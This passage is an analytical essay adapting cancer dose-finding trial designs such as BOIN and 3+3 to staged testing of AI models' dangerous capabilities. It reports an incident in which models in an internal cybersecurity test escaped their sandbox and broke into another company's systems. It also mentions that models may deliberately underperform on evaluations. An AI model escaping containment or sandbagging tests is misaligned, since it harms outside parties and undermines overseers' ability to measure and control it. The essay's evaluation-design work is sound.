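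Gao and colleagues asked BOIN's developers why the design uses one prior to set the boundaries and another to decide when to drop a dose. Under the three-rate prior used for the boundaries, three DLTs in three patients would give only a 69% chance that the dose is above target, and investigators would keep it. The uniform prior protects patients better here because it allows for DLT rates far above 42%.

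At low targets, however, the uniform prior is very strict. With a 30% target, it implies a 70% chance that a dose is too toxic before anyone has received it. With a 5% target, which an AI developer might prefer for harmful actions, that chance is 95%. A single event within the first six runs could then close a test level for good. A developer may want this strictness, but should choose it knowingly rather than accept it as a default.

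### Choosing the final dose

The 3+3 design chooses the dose below the first unsafe one. BOIN investigators instead combine the results from all the doses using isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true DLT rate never falls as the dose rises. Observed rates sometimes do fall, since a few patients at a low dose may be unlucky. Where this happens, investigators pool the neighbouring doses and give each the combined rate. They repeat this until no rate is lower than the one before it, then choose the dose whose rate is closest to φ.

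A real trial shows how this works. Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, list the results of a study of BI 2536, a drug for advanced solid tumours:

| Dose | DLTs | Observed rate | Rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |

With a target of 25%, the observed rates favour dose 1, which is 8.3 percentage points away. But the observed rate falls from dose 1 to dose 2, so investigators pool the two and get one DLT in 12 patients, or 8.3%, for each. Dose 3 is much further from the target. BOIN investigators break the tie by taking the higher dose if the shared rate is below the target φ and the lower dose if it is above. (Gao and colleagues noticed that the published design has no rule for a shared rate exactly equal to φ.) Here the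 shared rate is below φ, so they take dose 2, which the trial's own investigators also chose. The trial later gave dose 2 to six more patients, one of whom had a DLT, which brought the observed rate at dose 2 to 8.3% as well.

In a drug trial, it is reasonable to attribute a falling rate to chance. AI testers could not be so sure, because their ranking of the test levels might be wrong. If a supposedly milder test really causes more harm, pooling would hide that.

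### Simulated trials

Nobody knows the true DLT rates in a real trial, so statisticians mostly compare designs by simulation. They make up a set of true rates, called a scenario, run thousands of artificial trials on it, and count how often each design finds the right dose.

In 2016, Yuan and colleagues simulated trials of BOIN, 3+3 and mTPI, each with five doses and 30 patients. The target rates were 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, with 16 scenarios for each target and 10,000 trials for each scenario. BOIN and mTPI chose a dose for one patient at a time. Because 3+3 trials often stop early, the team gave any remaining patients the dose that 3+3 had selected, so that all three designs used similar numbers of patients.

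At a 25% target, BOIN found the MTD more often than 3+3 did, mostly by 12 to 16 percentage points. When the MTD was the highest of the five doses, BOIN found it almost three times as often. A 3+3 trial has to clear every lower dose first, and one unlucky cohort can stop escalation. BOIN's advantage over mTPI was often 6 to 10 points at targets of 15% and 20%, and smaller at higher targets.

To measure safety, Yuan and colleagues counted the trials in which more than 60%, or more than 80%, of the patients received doses above the MTD. They argue that investigators run a trial only once and care about the risk that it goes badly, which an average over thousands of trials can hide. mTPI did worst by this measure. At a 25% target, it often had more than a 40% chance of overdosing over 60% of the patients. In most scenarios, BOIN's risk of overdosing at least 80% of them was less than half of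 mTPI's. 3+3 was generally the safest design at targets of 25% and 30%, but it kept more patients on doses that were probably too low to help them.

An earlier simulation by Ji and Wang found mTPI safer than 3+3. Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to how the study matched sample sizes. It gave mTPI as many patients as 3+3 uses on average, about 14 in one of Yuan and colleagues' own scenarios. A trial that small often ends before reaching the most toxic doses, so almost any design looks safe. This objection seems right, and it applies to AI testing too, because a developer who allows only a few runs per level will see few harm events under any rule.

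BOIN's developers also wrote the 2016 study, and a later comparison was less favorable to BOIN. In 2018, Zhou, Yuan and Nie simulated 2,000 trials in each of 1,000 randomly generated scenarios, with six doses, 36 patients and a 25% target. Gao and colleagues reviewed the results for the FDA. BOIN was again more accurate than 3+3, by about 15 to 20 percentage points. But it was no better than 3+3 at avoiding doses with a true DLT rate of 33% or more, either when treating patients or when choosing the final dose. The Bayesian logistic regression model, which fits a curve to the results from all doses and limits the risk of overdosing, was the safest design overall but was less accurate than 3+3.

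Duan and colleagues compared the interval designs in 2021. They too used 1,000 random scenarios, with up to 30 patients and a 30% target toxicity rate, and applied the same safety rules to every design. They also included the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits a dose-toxicity curve after each cohort and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

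| Average over 1,000 scenarios | mTPI | mTPI-2 | BOIN and cumulative cohort | CRM | i3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that selected the MTD | 60% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Trials that selected a higher dose | 10% | 11% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| Patients treated at the MTD | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Patients treated above the MTD | 11% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

The designs' rates of correct selection differed by at most two percentage points. Each design's rate varied far more across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 14 or 15 points. The difficulty of the problem therefore matters much more than which rule the investigators pick.

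Two details limit what we can learn about BOIN from this comparison. Duan and colleagues set its boundaries at 0.25 and 0.35 instead of the defaults, which made it identical to their version of the cumulative cohort design. They also reported averages, so we cannot use their table to check the high risk of badly overdosed trials that Yuan and colleagues found for mTPI. Here too, the team had a stake in the outcome, since Ji helped develop mTPI, mTPI-2 and i3+3.

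In these simulations, the rules that pool all results at a dose level and compare them with a target are clearly more accurate than 3+3, but they still pick the wrong dose in more than a third of trials with 30 patients. The simulations draw each patient's outcome independently, so they provide no evidence about how the rules would perform on correlated AI test runs.

### Real trials, reanalysed

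Doctors often object that simulations are artificial. Silva and colleagues responded by applying BOIN and the CRM to published trials. They drew 60 trials at random from a larger collection and kept the 22 that followed 3+3 closely, found an MTD, reported their toxicity data and tested at least three doses. The median trial had four doses and 18 patients.

With a 25% target, BOIN's method for choosing the final dose matched the published MTD in 14 trials, chose the next dose up in eight, and never chose a lower one. With a 30% target, it chose a higher dose in nine. In one of the trials where the choices differed, which tested the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin, the 3+3 investigators chose a dose at which one of 12 patients had a DLT. At the next dose up, three of 12 did, which is exactly the 25% target.

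Silva and colleagues also replayed each trial 1,000 times, using BOIN to choose every dose from the beginning. They used the real patients' outcomes where they could and simulated the rest, which was about a quarter of the data for BOIN. The results were similar.

This is good evidence that the choice of rule changes real recommendations, but much weaker evidence that BOIN's recommendations are better, because nobody knows the true MTDs, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. The result also follows partly from arithmetic. In most of the eight trials, the dose that 3+3 chose had an observed rate of zero, and the dose above it often had two DLTs in six patients, or 33%, which is closer to the 25% target. But two DLTs in six patients are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%, so a doctor could reasonably prefer the lower dose.

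The advantage of the newer designs grew with the number of doses. Silva and colleagues think that 3+3 can be about as efficient in trials with only three doses, and its simplicity is an advantage. Many series of AI tests would have at most three or four levels, so a developer might lose little by choosing a cruder rule.

### The weight of the first few patients

Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, raise a more basic objection to any design that uses all the results so far to estimate the best dose and then gives that dose to the next cohort. They call these "long-memory" designs, a family that includes the CRM and interval designs. They argue that the first few cohorts have too much influence, because one early cohort can move the estimate a long way, while each later cohort changes the observed rate only slightly. The trial therefore tends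 to settle on one dose whether or not it is the right one.

To test this, they simulated trials with six doses and 32 patients in cohorts of two. In one scenario, the CRM most often gave the MTD to 11 of the 15 cohorts after the first, but in 14% of the trials it gave the MTD to two or fewer. They then kept the same 32 patients and changed only the order in which the patients joined the trial. The results varied almost as widely, so most of the variation came from the order. CRM trials that gave the same dose five times in a row early on were no more likely to have found the MTD.

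Oron and Hoff compared the long-memory designs with an "up-and-down" rule, which uses only the latest patients' results. In the version below, investigators lower the dose after every DLT and raise it after two patients in a row tolerate the current one. For each design, Oron and Hoff simulated 2,000 trials of 25 patients with seven doses, and another 2,000 with four.

| | CRM | Cumulative cohort | Up-and-down |
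|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven doses** | | | |
| Found the MTD | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Gave the MTD to at least half the patients | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| Gave the MTD to fewer patients than an even split would | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| **Four doses** | | | |
| Found the MTD | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| Gave the MTD to at least half the patients | 71% | 73% | 36% |
| Gave the MTD to fewer patients than an even split would | 18% | 11% | 4% |

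All three found the MTD about equally often. The long-memory designs had many more very good trials and also many more very bad ones.

Oron and Hoff tested the cumulative cohort design but not BOIN, which came later. Their objection very probably extends to BOIN, which is the same rule with different settings. For example, suppose the target DLT rate is 30% and two of six patients would have a DLT at some dose. If each cohort of three includes one of those two patients, investigators using BOIN stay at that dose throughout. If the first cohort includes both, its DLT rate is two in three, and the next cohort gets a lower dose. The elimination rule can make a bad start permanent, because three DLTs in the first three patients rule out the dose however well later patients might have done.

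Unlike doctors, AI testers can partly remedy this by making the first batch at each level much larger than three, so that no decision rests on a handful of runs. Using few levels also helps, as the lower half of the table shows. But testers should not treat a long stay at one level as proof that it is the right one.

### What the US regulator has accepted

The FDA recognised BOIN in December 2021, and its *Determination Letter* calls the design "fit-for-purpose" for phase I trials that seek the MTD. The decision covers only the version that the agency's reviewers had recommended, and investigators may still use other designs. The agency did not rank BOIN above its rivals. It said that BOIN had generally performed well in the simulations, that other designs might have done so too, and that such results depend on the scenarios. It also warned that BOIN may give inaccurate results if its assumptions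 fail, and named two cases, drug combinations whose toxicity may not rise steadily with dose and treatments whose side effects appear late. Both problems have close equivalents in AI testing.

By then, the agency had already begun questioning whether trials should aim for the MTD. Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era* dates the launch of Project Optimus to early 2021 and says it aimed to find doses that balance efficacy, safety and tolerability before approval. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, FDA's later guidance on dosage also moves away from the MTD. The guidance defines the optimal dosage as one that maximises benefit relative to risk, or achieves the desired effect with as little toxicity as possible. AgencyIQ's *FDA proposes guidance for dose optimization in oncology trials* quotes a draft in which the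 agency does not exempt even drugs on a fast track to approval.

Some trial designers have responded by finding the MTD as before and then randomising patients among several doses to compare benefit and harm. Others weigh efficacy against toxicity at every decision, as in BOIN12, an extension of BOIN. In both approaches, the DLT rate still limits how high a dose investigators may give, but it is no longer the only basis for choosing the best dose. An AI developer would probably want to treat a harm rate the same way, as a limit, because safety tests don't aim for a particular rate of accidents.

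## What stands in for the dose, the patient and the toxicity

An AI developer who adopts an interval rule has to choose substitutes for the dose, the patient and the side effects, and that choice determines what the rule tests for. Three sets of substitutes are plausible.

| Dose | Event | "Patient" | Event rate as the dose rises | What the MTD would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of the test conditions | Harm event | One run | Rises | The most hazardous conditions with a tolerable rate of harm events |
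| Difficulty of the task | Success event | One run, or one task | Falls | The difficulty at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as half the time |
| Capability of successive models | Serious harm | One model | Probably rises | The most capable model that does not cause unacceptable harm |

### Hazardous conditions as the dose

In the closest match to a drug trial, test levels ranked by hazard stand in for doses. At the lowest level, the model runs in a sealed environment. Higher levels might give it a simulated network, then live internet access, then live access with some safeguards switched off. Each run stands in for a patient, but runs of one model are more alike than patients are. The rule still raises the level when the toxicity rate is low and lowers it when the rate is high, though a developer would surely want a much lower target than 30%.

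The MTD would then be the most hazardous setting in which the model still behaves tolerably, which is an odd target because the benefit of testing in more hazardous settings may stop growing well before the hazard does. Oncologists raise the dose because more chemotherapy tends to have more effect on the tumour, whereas testers would raise the hazard because realistic conditions give better evidence about how the model will behave after release. If a simulated network gives the same evidence as a live one, testers have no reason to use the live one.

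Testers would also have to define the harm event the same way at every level. Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, a review of cancer dose-finding trials, point out that investigators keep one definition of a DLT across all the doses in a trial. A model's attempt to attack another computer does no damage in a sealed environment but might on the live internet. If testers counted only damage, every model would have no harm events at the sealed level and would move up. They therefore need to count the attempt itself, whether or not it does damage.

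A more awkward problem is that a model can change its own dose, whereas a patient on a 10 mg infusion cannot turn it into 100 mg. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Those runs were nominally at a low hazard level. Testers would therefore have to record the access a model actually had, which may differ from what they meant to give it. CSIS concludes that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real networks or advanced laboratories, so the top hazard levels may have to go untested.

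### Task difficulty as the dose

Many published dangerous-capability tests vary the difficulty of the task instead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. It completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control equipment.

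Success becomes rarer as tasks get harder, whereas toxicity becomes more common as the dose rises. If testers put "success" where the rule has "toxicity", the developer would end up giving its hardest tests only to its least capable models. Suppose testing starts with easy tasks on which a strong model succeeds 95% of the time. The model has an 86% chance of succeeding in all of the first three runs. Under BOIN with a 30% target, three successes in three runs would rule out that level and every level above it, so testing would end. A weak model that fails all three easy runs would move up to harder tasks, fail those too, and continue to the hardest level.

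The simplest repair is to count failures. Failures do become more common as tasks get harder, so all of BOIN's formulas apply again. For a target failure rate of 50%, with the usual settings of φ1 = 30% and φ2 = 70%, the boundaries are

λe = log(0.70 / 0.50) / log(0.35 / 0.15) = 0.397

λd = log(0.50 / 0.30) / log(0.35 / 0.15) = 0.603

Testers move to harder tasks if the model fails at most 39.7% of the time and to easier ones if it fails at least 60.3% of the time. The table shows both versions applied to the results for Mythos Preview.

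| Test | Success rate | Unreversed rule (30% target for successes) | Reversed rule (50% target for failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 73% | Go to easier tasks | Go to harder tasks |
| 32-step attack | 30% | Stay | Go to easier tasks |
| Cooling Tower | 0% | Go to harder tasks | Go to easier tasks |

The unreversed rule keeps testers at the 32-step attack only because the model happened to succeed 3 times in 10. After 2 successes, they would move up to tasks the model cannot do, and keep moving up as it failed. After 4, they would move down to tasks it does easily, and keep moving down as it succeeded. The reversed rule moves testers back towards the target from either side. Here they would alternate between the expert tasks and the 32-step attack, because no level in between has a failure rate near 50%, a gap that a shorter attack would fill.

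But testers should leave out BOIN's rule for dropping a dose. At a 50% target, the rule would permanently end testing at a level and all harder levels after four failures in four runs. This protects patients in a drug trial, but here it would only stop testers from finding out what the model can do. The institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt and saw it still improving at that limit, so an early failure may just mean the attempt was too short.

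### Staircases and adaptive tests

The reversed rule is closely related to the staircase, or up-and-down, method that Oron and Hoff compared with the long-memory designs. *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008) treats such methods as ways to find the dose at which a chosen share of subjects respond. In the simplest version, testers raise the difficulty one step after each success and lower it one step after each failure. The difficulty settles around the level where the success rate is 50%, because moves up and down are equally likely there.

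Other versions settle at different event rates. In the version Oron and Hoff simulated, the dose goes up only after two patients in a row without the event. Moves up and down balance when (1 − p)² = ½, where p is the probability of the event, so p is about 29%. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) puts the long-run centre slightly below that. To find the difficulty at which a model succeeds about 29% of the time, a tester would make tasks harder after any success and easier after two failures in a row. This lower target may suit dangerous tasks better, since an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need to succeed half the time.

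The usual reason for aiming at 50% is that it gives the most information. In the Rasch model, a standard model from educational testing, the chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty β:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a model has probability p of passing a task, one run gives p(1 − p) units of information about its ability. That is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. One run of a task the model passes half the time gives about as much information as 25 runs of a task it passes 99% of the time.

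AI researchers already use this idea, though they took it from school testing, not medicine. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated how hard each question was from the results of 102 models. It then tested other models by always choosing the question that would be most informative about the model's ability, given its answers so far. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection and gave steadier and more valid results.

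*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes even closer to an interval rule. It makes a request harder by adding "skills", such as a role-play frame or a length limit. The search shifts towards more skills if the model passes too easily, shifts towards fewer if it fails too often, and favours the current number if the pass rate is near 50%. A dose-finding trial makes the same three decisions in reverse. But the paper tests refusals, instruction-following and resistance to flattery, not tasks that would be dangerous to complete.

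The MTD in this version also has an existing equivalent, which is the length of cyber task that models complete half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures length by the time a human expert would need, and it reports a rise from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. This figure measures ability, not tolerance. A staircase could estimate it with fewer runs but would not make the testing safer.

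The choice of "patient" also matters, because ten runs of one task measure how reliably the model does that task, while one run of each of ten tasks gives more information about the whole level. Wang and colleagues ran each item 40 times per model to tell chance variation apart from items that did not fit the scale.

In an uplift study, the patient is a person again. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing people working alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. They measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the AI by that of people without it. An interval rule based on a single rate cannot account for this ratio. If 40% of assisted novices complete a task, the uplift is fourfold when 10% of unassisted novices complete it, but there is no uplift when 40% of them do.

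Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using past studies to predict uplift from cheap benchmark scores, and running a new human trial mainly when the predicted uplift exceeds a preset limit. This would be a real rule for moving to a more expensive level of testing, but it works only if the benchmark scores predict uplift.

### Successive models as the dose

A developer could also treat each new model as the next dose. If serious harm after release counts as the toxicity, each dose level has only one model, and the same society receives every dose.

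With a single observation per level, no result can fall inside the interval. BOIN's table for one patient therefore has only two entries, up after no event and down after an event. A developer who followed it would keep releasing more capable models until one did serious harm, which is what dangerous-capability tests are meant to prevent.

Returning to a lower dose is hardly possible either. In a drug trial, the next patient gets a lower dose and is unaffected by the higher one. A developer can withdraw a model, but the knowledge of how to build it remains, and competitors continue their own work. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. Less than a month after Mythos Preview was announced, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In a later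 comparison on narrower cyber tasks, the institute found that GLM-5.2, whose weights are public and so can't be recalled, performed about as well as the leading models released four months before it.

Investigators in a drug trial also set the size of each step beforehand, whereas a developer learns how big a step was by testing the finished model. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute's estimates of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks, which fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

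Finding a maximum tolerated dose (MTD) requires data from doses above and below it. If the dose is a model's capability, that would mean deliberately releasing a model that is too dangerous, so interval rules are unsuitable for deciding how capable the next model should be. They can at most guide the tests of one model.

### Can testers put the levels in order?

Every interval design assumes the event rate rises with the dose. Brock and colleagues checked this against 115 papers on cancer trials published between 2008 and 2014. They fitted a flexible curve to each set of doses, 155 for toxicity and 93 for tumour response, and compared the fitted rates at the lowest and highest doses. Toxicity rose in most trials and for all types of treatment. Tumour response mostly did not rise, even for chemotherapy, although investigators had assumed it would. In one large trial of the antibody pembrolizumab,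 patients on 2 mg and 10 mg per kilogram did about equally well.

The evidence that toxicity rises with dose is good but may be somewhat inflated, as Brock and colleagues acknowledge. Investigators stop raising the dose when they see too many dose-limiting toxicities, so a few unlucky patients can make a dose the last one tested, and the curve will then seem to rise at the end. Most trials were also very small, but they were large enough to show a clear trend in toxicity, which makes the contrast with response more striking.

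Some doses can't be ranked against each other. In Brock and colleagues' two-drug example, 10 mg of drug A with 20 mg of drug B is neither a higher nor a lower dose than 20 mg of A with 10 mg of B, though 20 mg of each is higher than both. AI test conditions can be hard to rank by hazard for the same reason. Live internet access with every safeguard on may be more or less hazardous than a simulated network with the safeguards off. Brock and colleagues split such doses into series that they could order, and testers could do the same by changing one feature at a time.

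Difficulty is easier to rank because testers can measure it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for example, estimates how hard each question is from the answers of many models. But a single scale is a simplification. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall accuracy can solve different kinds of problem. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet Mythos Preview completed the long attack one more time than GPT-5.5. These gaps are too small to prove that the order reverses, but testers should not assume that the better model at one level is better at the next. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they put all six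 of their benchmarks on one scale than when they gave each its own. This suggests that testers should order levels within one field, such as cyberattack, and not across fields.

A failure can also mislead testers about which level the model has reached. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of Cooling Tower, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

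### Precursor abilities

Staged testing also depends on the premise that weaker "precursor" abilities appear before dangerous ones. Developers rely on this premise whenever they skip a hard test because the model failed an easier one.

Several proposals use this premise to arrange abilities in a ladder. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes a "zoning taxonomy", a chain in which each ability helps to cause the next, ending in a dangerous one such as breaking into a bank vault. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on such chains, so that precursors can serve as "penultimate redlines", the last warning before the dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute already sorts its cyber tasks into four tiers by the human experience they require. Apprentice tasks require less than a year, and expert tasks usually require more than ten.

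The CSIS ladder measures how far a particular person or group is from being able to cause a particular harm. Each starts with some rungs in place, such as money, materials or training, and AI may supply others. A model that adds one rung could help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal and a novice hardly at all. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed multi-stage laboratory work. These results fit a ladder on which writing a protocol comes before doing the laboratory work, but success with the protocol did not show how far people still were from completing that work. The height of a rung also doesn't show how bad the harm would be, since CSIS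 measures only how hard the rung is to reach.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the premise assumes both that precursors exist in a form testers can measure and that testers will detect them before the dangerous ability emerges. If both assumptions hold, the developer has time to prepare. If the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is smaller than expected, the dangerous ability may arrive between two rounds of tests. If the two have a common cause, they may appear together and give no warning.

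Part of the case for precursors is logical, since a model cannot complete a 32-step attack without completing the first step. Where the dangerous task contains the easier one, this guarantees the order in which the model becomes capable of them, but not a gap between them. The argument fails if the model finds another route.

The case for a gap rests on evidence that AI improves gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues for "approximate continuity", the idea that general ability grows fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It cites work in which researchers predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times the computing power. Scores on single tasks do sometimes jump suddenly, but mostly by less than 50 points. A literature search found only a few cases in which a model went from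 guessing to scoring more than 90%, and the two cases described in the paper each followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation.

The best-known counterexamples come from earlier models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. With so few sizes tested, though, a smooth rise could look like a jump.

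Some jumps also depend on what the tester counts. Suppose a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with the same probability, independently of the others, and one failed step ends the attempt.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A small gain per step becomes a large gain in completed attacks. The institute's results show a similar pattern: the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and completed no attacks, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed 3 in 10 attacks. Testers who counted steps would have had more warning. The Google DeepMind paper accepts that better measures make progress look smoother, but objects that completing the task is often what matters in practice, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump.

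Better elicitation can also remove the gap without any new training. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Given new tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A developer who stopped at the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

A common cause seems plausible for cyberattack skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute regards Mythos Preview's abilities as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, easy and hard cyber skills may improve almost together. But general coding ability, which developers measure constantly, could then serve as a warning sign.

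The evidence for the order of the levels is stronger than the evidence for the size of any gap between them. Dose-finding has the same weakness, because it assumes only that each dose is at least as toxic as the one before. Investigators handle this by raising the dose in small steps. AI testers can add levels within one model's tests, but they cannot control how much capabilities change from one model to the next.

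### What gaps in testing cost

Bova and colleagues express the idea of ordered levels mathematically, using a scale of danger from 0 to 10. The tests at each level have a detection rate, r, which describes how readily they reveal that a model has reached that level. Testers take the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate. Tests above the model's true level always come back negative.

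Suppose policy sets a danger threshold at y\*, and the model's true danger has risen to y. If r is constant, the chance that testers have still not noticed the crossing is

exp(−r × (y − y\*))

If r varies, each stretch of the scale contributes its rate times its length. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold at 5 and two sets of tests, whose results correspond to detection rates of 2 and 0.5. The table gives the chance of missing the crossing altogether, even when danger reaches 10. The last row is for testers who never go beyond level 6, using the same formula.

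| Tests above level 6 | Strong tests (r = 2) | Weak tests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| As good as those below | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Much weaker (r = 0.1) | 9% | 41% |
| None | 14% | 61% |

If the threshold lies in the range where tests are weak, the chance of missing it exceeds 80% for both sets. Testers who test only the high levels, however, cannot see danger building up and may have no safeguards ready when a test finally detects it. Bova and colleagues therefore advise dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests well above it.

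The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues tried to connect their model to real evaluations but could not infer detection rates from them, and they expect several of the model's assumptions to fail in practice. One doubtful assumption is that AI models do not deliberately underperform. Whatever the exact rates, testers who stop at the first level an AI model fails have no chance of detecting anything above it, and the failure may have come from poor elicitation.

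The advice to test well above the current level conflicts with dose escalation, in which investigators would never give dose 5 to a few patients while the rest were still on dose 2. AI testers can usually ignore that restriction for difficulty. A failed attempt at a very hard task in a sealed environment uses time and computing power, so some runs at the top of the scale are worth doing from the start. Testers should keep the restriction for hazard, because one run under the most hazardous conditions could do the damage that starting at lower levels is meant to prevent.

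## Choosing a target rate when one event may be serious

When testers rank their levels by hazard, the target rate φ is the share of runs in which they accept a harm event. An AI developer who copied oncology's usual 30% would accept an attempted attack on a real computer in almost every third run. (Tests ranked by difficulty do not raise this problem, because there φ only determines which failure rate the testers look for.)

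### Why oncologists accept 20–30%

The acceptable DLT rate in a drug trial depends on the disease, the treatment, the available alternatives, the patients' general fitness and which side effects count as DLTs, according to Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. They note that some trials have accepted rates as high as 40%. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, write that investigators set the target high when the DLT is temporary, correctable or not fatal, and low when it is life-threatening. A typical DLT, such as a very low platelet count, is serious but usually treatable.

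The patient who takes the risk may also benefit. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite an analysis of 465 phase I cancer protocols, in which the response rate doubled over two decades to 18%, while fewer than 1% of patients died from the treatment. However, *Therapeutic outcome of early-phase clinical trials in multiple myeloma* reports that researchers still disagree about whether phase I trials benefit patients enough to justify the risks. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* reports that about 1 in 10 children respond and 1 in 50 die from drug-related events. In the trials that reported both outcomes, about 27% of children with blood cancers responded, but only 3% of those with solid tumours. Even so, patients or their parents have agreed to the risk, usually after standard treatments have failed.

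None of this applies when a harm event affects outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test in which OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and gained nothing from it. Testers also can't count on such damage being reversible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and affected stakeholders most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them.

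Vaccine trials are a closer precedent, because the volunteers are healthy. Investigators in these trials often set the safety limit as a count of adverse events instead of a percentage. *Safety and immunogenicity of novel respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) vaccines* describes a trial in which one volunteer received the first injection and another the first nasal dose, and investigators watched both for at least 48 hours before treating anyone else. One serious adverse reaction, or two severe events that the vaccine might have caused, would halt dose escalation. *A phase 1, single-center, randomized, dose finding study* describes a COVID-19 vaccine trial in which vaccination stops for a safety review after one grade 4 event or two grade 3 events, unless something else explains them. Neither limit changes with the number of people vaccinated. Unlike outsiders harmed in an AI accident, these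 volunteers have consented to the risk.

### BOIN with a target of one in a thousand

Suppose a developer sets φ at 0.001, or one harm event in 1,000 runs. The number is only an illustration. With the usual settings, φ1 is 0.0006, φ2 is 0.0014, and the boundaries are

λe = log(0.9994 / 0.999) / log[(0.001 × 0.9994) / (0.0006 × 0.999)] = 0.00078

λd = log(0.999 / 0.9986) / log[(0.0014 × 0.999) / (0.001 × 0.9986)] = 0.00119

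In counts, they give the following rule:

| Harm events at this level | Go down | Stay | Go up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | From the first run |
| 1 | Up to 841 runs | 842 to 1,277 runs | From 1,278 runs |
| 2 | Up to 1,682 runs | 1,683 to 2,554 runs | From 2,555 runs |

The rows for one and two events are reasonable, if strict. At a level with a true rate of 0.0006, which is well below the target, testers would still have a 40% chance of seeing an event within 841 runs and stepping down. A developer worried about outsiders might accept that.

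The template's main defect is in the row for zero events. An observed rate of zero is below any escalation boundary, so a single clean run permits a step up, even if the target is one in a million. In the calculation behind λe, a clean run has a probability of 99.94% if the true rate is φ1 and 99.90% if it is φ. BOIN goes up because the first probability is larger, regardless of how small the difference is. After that run, going up has a 66.65% chance of being the wrong decision, compared with 66.67% for staying. Going up is therefore still "optimal" by BOIN's own criterion, even though the run provides almost no evidence about which rate is true.

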